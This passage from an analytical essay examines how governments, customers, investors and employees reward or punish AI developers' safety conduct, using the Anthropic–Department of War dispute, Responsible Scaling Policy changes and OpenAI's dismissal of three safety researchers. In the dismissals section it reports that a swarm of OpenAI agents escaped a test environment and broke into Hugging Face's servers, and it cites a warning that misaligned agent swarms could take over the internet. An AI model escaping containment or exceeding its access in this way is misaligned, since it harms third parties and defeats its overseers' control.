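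On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, argues that the September ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what could make them a supply-chain risk.

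### What the department punished

To use this dispute in a model, we need to know which conduct the department objected to. It may have objected to the two bans themselves, in which case any developer that insisted on them would face the same penalty. Or it may have objected to Anthropic's public criticism, in which case a developer could have avoided the penalty by keeping the same terms quietly.

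The California court concluded that officials punished Anthropic for its criticism. The bans had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude. The records contain no mention of a supply-chain risk until after the disagreement became public, and the department's own memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. Negotiations also continued after the punishment, which would be odd if officials feared sabotage.

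The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the government acted only after the company refused to remove its restrictions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May suggested that the unpredictability of AI and a lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the supply-risk label.

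On the evidence, the criticism explains the severity and timing of the punishment better than it explains the original disagreement. The department was already demanding that Anthropic drop the bans when Amodei publicly refused, and Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The department would therefore probably pay more for a model without the bans. How much of the later penalty was for the bans and how much was for the publicity is still disputed.

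Other parts of the government reacted in different ways. Many agencies cut off Claude within days, but on the president's orders. In April Anthropic offered government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and held what it called productive talks with White House officials. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. These agencies apparently wanted a capable model even from a supplier that the Department of War had labelled a risk. A list of audiences should therefore split "the government" into more than one row.

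### How customers responded to the dispute

The $200 million agreement was small relative to Anthropic's later revenue. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the agreement would have been about 0.15% of it. The ban on dealing with contractors threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". That is a forecast by a company seeking the court's protection, and most of the predicted loss hadn't happened.

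The court recorded some actual responses. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Trade associations reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships.

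These customers were reacting to the government's threat, and even a contractor that privately admired the bans would have had to consider leaving. When one audience can punish another for dealing with a firm, adding up what each would pay on its own understates how much the firm loses by offending the powerful one.

The injunction of 26 March limited the measures after a month, so customers were responding to a threat that courts might lift. Anthropic's revenue doesn't show the dispute's effect either. It grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers a slowdown and attributes to competition from OpenAI, some poorly received models and possibly the season. Without the dispute, revenue might have been higher, or lower if the refusal won Anthropic customers.

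The effect on OpenAI is even harder to assess. It announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published on 4 March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". The court's account of the harm contains no figures for consumer downloads or cancelled subscriptions at either company, or for customers who moved between them.

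A change in subscriptions that spring could be a response to Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban. Gillingham and colleagues' method would help separate the effects of the ban and the launch. If subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT diverged after 27 February, and did so most in strongly Democratic or Republican counties, politics would be a more likely cause than a product launch. A spike in downloads might also be temporary, as the spike in Goya's sales was, so researchers would need to follow the new subscribers for several months to see whether they stayed.

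### Investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that risks fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. One is that AI could cause "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and another is that no insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

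The prospectus also lists the Pentagon dispute as a risk. It warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that a loss is possible, but not how likely or how large it is.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company wants credit for its mission while sounding as normal as possible. He also reports that Anthropic won't slow AI development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. A company that expected investors to pay extra for costly safeguards would have good reason to emphasise them. But Mowshowitz is only one reader, and lawyers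 and securities rules shape what a prospectus contains.

Anthropic's valuation is another possible source of evidence. When the slower third-quarter growth became known, prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, marked the company down by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the drop was small because people already knew that its models had been through a rough patch. Growth and competition also affect the valuation, so its level can't show whether investors value Anthropic more or less for its safeguards.

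A decision by the full D.C. Circuit could provide a better test. If the shares moved sharply within minutes of the ruling, and rival developers' shares didn't, the size of the move would show how much investors thought the dispute was worth. Even this would measure the value of the government's business and goodwill, not the value of the two bans.

The Clearinghouse's record of the D.C. case lists a brief supporting Anthropic from a group of investors that includes the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network and Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Other investors told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures. The groups behind the brief have social aims, so their views may be a poor guide to those of the funds that hold most of the world's shares.

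Investors also have limited power over what Anthropic does. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will keep control through a special share. Shareholders can still affect how much it costs Anthropic to raise capital, which matters because the company has about $131 billion in hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

### Employees

Employees gave the clearest public support for Anthropic's position. In the California case, 38 people who worked for major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. In the D.C. case, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. Company loyalty can't explain their support, since Anthropic competes with their employers.

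More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing of this kind would bind every developer, so people may sign the letter and still not want their own employer to slow down alone, especially if they own its shares.

Briefs and letters also attract people with the strongest views. The first step's sum depends on whether a developer's safeguards help it to recruit and keep staff, or to pay them less, and none of these documents measures that. Resignations could be misleading too, since a researcher may leave for more money, a different project or their own start-up. A useful comparison would follow similar staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before and after 27 February, and count how many accepted job offers, how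 many left and where they went. It would have to include engineers as well as safety researchers, because safety researchers are probably the most likely to care about safeguards.

### What each audience can see

The fourth step showed that the same rewards can produce different conduct depending on who sees what. Users see refusals immediately, but they can't see how thoroughly a developer tested a model before release. Outsiders can also track refusals systematically. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents an auditing system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues. The system detected changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced.

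The Department of War sees its own contract terms, and it tests each new Claude model with cloud providers before using it. The court's order doesn't suggest that the department can inspect how Anthropic trained the model, and officials described Claude as a "black box". Business customers see their own terms and how the product behaves, but usually not other customers' terms. Investors depend mostly on what the company discloses.

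Employees are best placed to see their own company's testing and internal decisions, and what they see can reach others. Amodei's memo to staff was in the press within a week. A developer that tells its engineers one thing and the government another can't count on each hearing only its own version.

The table sets out what the evidence supports for each audience. "Strength" refers to the evidence that the audience rewards the conduct listed.

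| Audience | Conduct it rewards | Evidence | Strength | Does it see the conduct directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | Answering, or helping in part, over flat refusal | Votes (Pasch), continued conversations (Kireyev), ratings (*Let Them Down Easy!*) | Strong for immediate reactions; subscriptions not measured | Refusals yes, testing no |
| Department of War | Allowing all lawful uses, and perhaps not criticising it in public | Contract demands and the ban (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) | Strong for the first, disputed for the second; one case | Terms and model behaviour yes, training no |
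| Other federal agencies | Strong capabilities, especially in cybersecurity | Talks about Mythos and its reported use (same court order) | Moderate | Mostly yes, by using the model |
| Business customers | Staying on good terms with the government | Over 100 worried customers and one recorded switch (same court order) | Moderate for concern, weak for lost revenue | Own terms yes, other customers' terms rarely |
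| Investors | Unclear | Prospectus (Nolan, Mowshowitz), one brief | Weak | Mostly no, they rely on disclosures |
| AI companies' employees | Limits on surveillance and weapons; industry-wide pacing | Court briefs and an open letter | Moderate for stated views; hiring and departures not measured | Often, at their own company |

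## Seventh step: derive predictions for AI developers' safety conduct and test them

Anthropic's leaders expect a reputation for safety to benefit the company and expect competitors to copy whatever earned it. They call this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the mechanism. Many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts a job, he asks them to mention X to the companies they turned down. Those companies then nearly always become "much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this works best when Anthropic leads, though it still works to some extent when Anthropic is behind.

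The best evidence for the argument is the spread of written safety frameworks. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's review of the policy (2026). In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

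In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting mechanism but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X whether or not they care about it, which leads other companies to overestimate how much X matters to recruits. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability makes everyone else go faster.

The earlier steps support the race to the top on a practice if it brings the developer a net gain, the people who value it can see it, and it doesn't look like something a bad developer would do. Even then, it may cost too much for one company to adopt alone. Suppose a practice makes hiring easier, which is worth 5 next month. It costs 2 this month if rivals have adopted it too, and 8 if they haven't, because they then pull ahead. At δ = 0.9, the hiring benefit is worth 4.5 today, so a developer will adopt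 the practice if its rivals have and refuse if they haven't, and the industry can get stuck with either everyone or no one adopting it.

One developer can start that race because publishing a framework costs little, even for a company that does it alone, whereas halting a training run alone is expensive. Anthropic's review fits this pattern. In it, Anthropic counts the spread of frameworks, and of filters against requests about biological weapons, as successes, but says that the strictest safeguards in its old policy might be impossible without collective action.

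Audiences that want opposite things should produce other kinds of conduct. The predictions in the table are inferences from the earlier steps, because the models behind them aren't about AI developers.

| Prediction | When it should hold | What we would observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague middle positions | All audiences see the same statements, and each will accept a middle course or buy while unsure | Promises that each side can read in its own way | Clear public positions that a paying audience dislikes |
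| Strict in public, looser in private | Each audience sees only its own terms | Private terms with fewer limits, and secrecy about the difference | Refusing a private buyer at a real cost |
| Avoiding warranted acts | Outsiders can't tell whether an act was warranted, and one audience matters far more than the others | Justified delays, or justified relaxations, that don't happen | Taking such an act while that audience is watching |
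| Risk statements that stop informing | One audience's reaction outweighs the others', or nobody finds out who was right | Similar wording for models with different test results | Statements that follow the tests even when this is costly |
| Specialising in one audience | Customers care how the developer treats others but can't check | Developers give up paying customers and grow less alike | Developers court everyone, and their policies converge |

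### Vague middle positions

In the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, it would put stricter safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The table lists the main later changes, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

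| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Allows longer between full evaluations and replaces some fixed testing rules with general requirements |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds capability thresholds, but drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | No longer requires current security measures to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the implied promise to pause, and adds regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of non-binding goals |
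| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, but requires Anthropic to disclose redactions |

The overall move towards flexibility seems to fit the first prediction, but the older policy was arguably vaguer. As Williams and Freund point out, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, yet many readers thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, agrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get that impression. The older policy could therefore appeal both to people who wanted a firm promise and, because of the footnote, to people who feared delays.

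Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is weaker but clearer about which safeguards the company will maintain whatever others do and which it only recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic lost some trust by being this clear. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

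Anthropic attributes the change mainly to competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that its capability thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

Political pressure could have influenced the rewrite more directly. Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day of the Department of War's ultimatum. The ultimatum itself can't have caused the rewrite, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had set one of the new roadmap's goals by 19 February. But the dispute had begun months earlier, so the dates don't rule out its influence.

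Looking at which promises Anthropic dropped is a better way to separate the explanations. If it were trying to please opposed audiences, it should have softened the promises they disagree about. But it also weakened a promise about future protection against the theft of its models by hostile states, which safety-minded employees want and a defence ministry presumably wants too. Cost and competition explain that change better than opposed audiences do.

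OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar exception. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had broadened its own exception six months earlier, though the dates don't prove that OpenAI copied it. Copying can spread exceptions as well as safeguards, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

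Two days after releasing version 3.0, Anthropic publicly refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This took a clear position on the point where its audiences disagreed, which counts against the prediction.

### Strict in public, looser in private

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Department of War had looser terms than those for the public, as predicted. But offering different terms to different customers can be ordinary business, as the fourth step showed. The difference supports the prediction only if the developer hides it from people who would object.

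Anthropic also kept the two bans through months of private negotiation, when a concession would have been hardest for outsiders to see. This is evidence against the prediction, though not very strong, because employees or journalists might well have found out about a secret concession. Anthropic may therefore never have been able to count on separate observation.

The Risk Reports offer a cleaner test. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees see the full report, other regular-clearance staff see a lightly redacted version, and the public sees a more heavily redacted one. The redacted passages would tend to contain bad news if Anthropic were trying to look stricter in public than it does internally, but mostly technical details if it were only protecting trade secrets and security.

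Readers of the public version can't tell which is true, but an outside reviewer with the full text could. The policy requires such a review only if the redactions are significant and the model is extremely capable, for example able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Otherwise, a review happens only if Anthropic or the Trust asks for one.

### Avoiding acts that look suspicious

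In the second step, an honest company made bad decisions about its safeguards when one audience's business was worth more than about 1.8 times the other's. Investors could matter that much to a company that needs as much capital as Anthropic does. If they fear that its leaders are too attached to caution, a delay would look bad to them even when the risks justified it. The model therefore predicts that Anthropic would avoid delays around the time of its share sale.

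SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, published when Anthropic first filed to go public, raised the possibility that analysts would call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first, even if Anthropic had made the right decision.

Anthropic's conduct around the sale doesn't fit the prediction well. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had just activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the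 general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic gave up development time and staff to take these steps. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

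*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may like caution more than the prediction assumes, or they may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased models were very powerful, which is how an audience that suspects hype would read a warning. If investors had concluded that the whole race was slowing down, rival developers' shares should have moved too.

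The prediction could still be right, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after it sold its shares. If it decided on the delay before the sale, it may have waited to announce it because it feared investors' reaction.

Amodei gives another explanation, that his beliefs about the risks changed. In his September essay, he writes that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that a serious incident at OpenAI showed what poorly aligned agents could do. He says that no specific incident or concern at Anthropic caused the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted the company to meet a "higher standard of safety". Changed beliefs explain a costly delay at least as well as any model of reputation.

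The clearest case of a developer with a reason to avoid a warranted step is older and had more to do with cost. Under the earlier versions of the policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund note that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, which could have misled outsiders about the risk.

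### Risk statements that stop informing

To test this prediction, we need to know whether a developer's statements change when its evidence does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" in its headings, but describes safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that misalignment exists. A company that wanted to reassure everybody would probably have avoided the second phrase. Still, one report can't show whether the wording follows the evidence from model to model.

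Statements in the middle of the scale can also be honest. Anthropic says that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. Those tests don't prove that the risk is high either, and by the time a long laboratory study ends, more powerful models are available. An honest developer and one that was avoiding both extremes might therefore publish the same assessment. According to the third step, candour is most fragile in this situation, because listeners may never learn who was right.

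Amodei's warnings are more specific. In September he wrote that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. He also acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype. A warning with a time frame counts against the prediction, but nobody will be able to judge the warning fairly if companies improve their safeguards in the meantime.

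Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took a risk seriously. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model anyway wouldn't cause the same reaction. So a developer can publish more about risk while giving up pauses, its most convincing way of warning people.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A risk statement also depends on what employees are willing to report. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August.

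On 1 October news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies denying they had mishandled anything. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak and operate" as they had until the week before.

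Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It cited a breach of trust but didn't specify exactly what the researchers had done.

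The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Researchers can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer, and companies have ordinary reasons to enforce such rules. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on which account is right. An employee who talks frankly with an outside evaluator may look like a careless leaker to the employer. If employees don't know which conversations are allowed, honest ones will avoid some that the evaluator needs. A researcher who values the job at 200, and thinks one such conversation adds a 2% chance of losing it, will speak only if the matter seems worth more than the expected loss of 4.

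This resembles the mechanic's problem, with the employee as the mechanic and the employer as the customer. Clear rules about what employees may share would reduce the problem. To distinguish the predicted effect from ordinary enforcement, we would need to know whether OpenAI gave the same treatment to people who shared equally sensitive material for commercial reasons. Evaluators could also report whether OpenAI's employees became less forthcoming after October.

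### Specialising in one audience

The race to the top should make developers more alike, while specialisation should make them less so. The spread of frameworks is evidence of convergence. So is Anthropic's promise, in version 3.4, to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost.

The split over military work looks more like specialisation, since OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War just as Anthropic lost its own. But Anthropic tried to keep the department as a customer and kept courting other parts of the government. Its Transparency Hub also describes programmes for scientists, teachers, charities and small businesses, although these groups have no obvious reason to oppose each other.

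Most of a developer's customers probably don't meet the condition for this prediction, because few people who pay for a chatbot care how the developer treats others. If developers do specialise, they will more likely do so to keep employees, who care more about what their work is used for.

### What changes when audiences see the same facts

New laws will let outsiders see more of what developers do. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares California's law with New York's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar framework requirement but a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison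 Foerster, July 2026).

In the first section's hospital example, the most the company would spend on tests fell to 2.8 a month when customers took a year to find out about lapses. If they found out within California's deadline of 15 days, the limit would be about 9.5, and within New York's 72 hours it would be about 9.9. California's deadline would therefore bring most of the gain, and New York's would add only a little more.

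In practice the gain would be smaller. A developer can skip tests for a long time before anything goes wrong, and the reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident. Under SB 53, developers also send these reports to a state office, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests, so customers may never see them. Anyone can read the published frameworks, but they describe what a developer says it will do.

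Audits could have a large effect on private concessions. In the fourth step's example, pleasing each audience separately stopped being the best policy once the chance that everybody would see everything reached 1.2% a month, or about one in seven a year. An annual audit could easily raise the chance above that level, provided the auditors examined how the developer treats different customers and published their findings.

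Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see more than an annual auditor. Amodei's September essay proposed giving them the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with some such evaluators, and the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep a similar promise. If the evaluators publish their findings, a developer will find it harder to issue risk statements that don't match its tests. But evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them, so disputes like the one at OpenAI could limit what they learn.

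### Where more visibility could backfire

Developers can behave worse when the public sees more of what they do but not why, as with the refusal rules in the second step. Publishing the test results behind each decision would help.

Publicity can also make developers' reports to regulators less honest. A developer may tell a regulator about a fault that it would deny if investors were listening, as in the fifth step's example of subversion. If every incident report became public immediately, developers would have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. SB 53's confidentiality may therefore give regulators better information while leaving customers with less.

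The audits have the same problem as credit ratings, because an auditor known for finding faults may lose clients if developers choose and pay their own auditors. The law would make this worse in one respect, because a legally required certificate is useful to a careless developer even if nobody respects the auditor, whereas a voluntary one has little value if no good firm holds it. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by barring outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company and preferring those who don't depend on AI developers for all their revenue.

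Minimum safety standards can backfire for a different reason. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The specialist starts from the level of safety the first company reached. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a minimum standard, each adds 1 unit and the product reaches 2.

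Now a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.9. The first company can choose to add nothing, because the specialist will have to supply the full amount and can still make a small profit. The first company's profit rises from 3 to 3.8, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the law. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can avoid this and leave both better off.

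### How this analysis goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to choose a model after seeing what a developer did. A vague policy can then be explained as compromise, a strict policy as specialisation, a delay as a signal to employees, and no delay as fear of investors. If each of the five patterns had a 40% chance of appearing in a given year for unrelated reasons, the chance of seeing at least one would be 92%.

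The remedy is to write down in advance what each audience rewards and what the developer can therefore be expected to do. Several chances to do this are coming up. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027. Someone could predict now how its wording will differ from the August report's if the newer models do worse on safety tests. Anthropic's postponed training run is due to start in January, and Amodei has said the company would delay it further if necessary. Anyone who thinks investors dislike caution could predict now how the shares would react to another delay.

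Another mistake is to treat a company as a single decision-maker. The researchers and managers at OpenAI disagreed about what the company's interests required. Policies can also change because different people are making them. Karnofsky, who argued for version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he helped to remove. From outside, a change like this can look like one decision-maker responding to new incentives.

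Compliance with the law can also easily be mistaken for concern about reputation. Anthropic keeps two documents, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, but the compliance framework covers them. Someone who read only the voluntary policy might think Anthropic had stopped assessing these risks because no audience rewarded the work, while someone who read only the compliance framework might attribute legally required work to concern about reputation. Conduct that exceeds the legal minimum is better evidence about reputation, but there will be less of it to study as more of these laws take effect.
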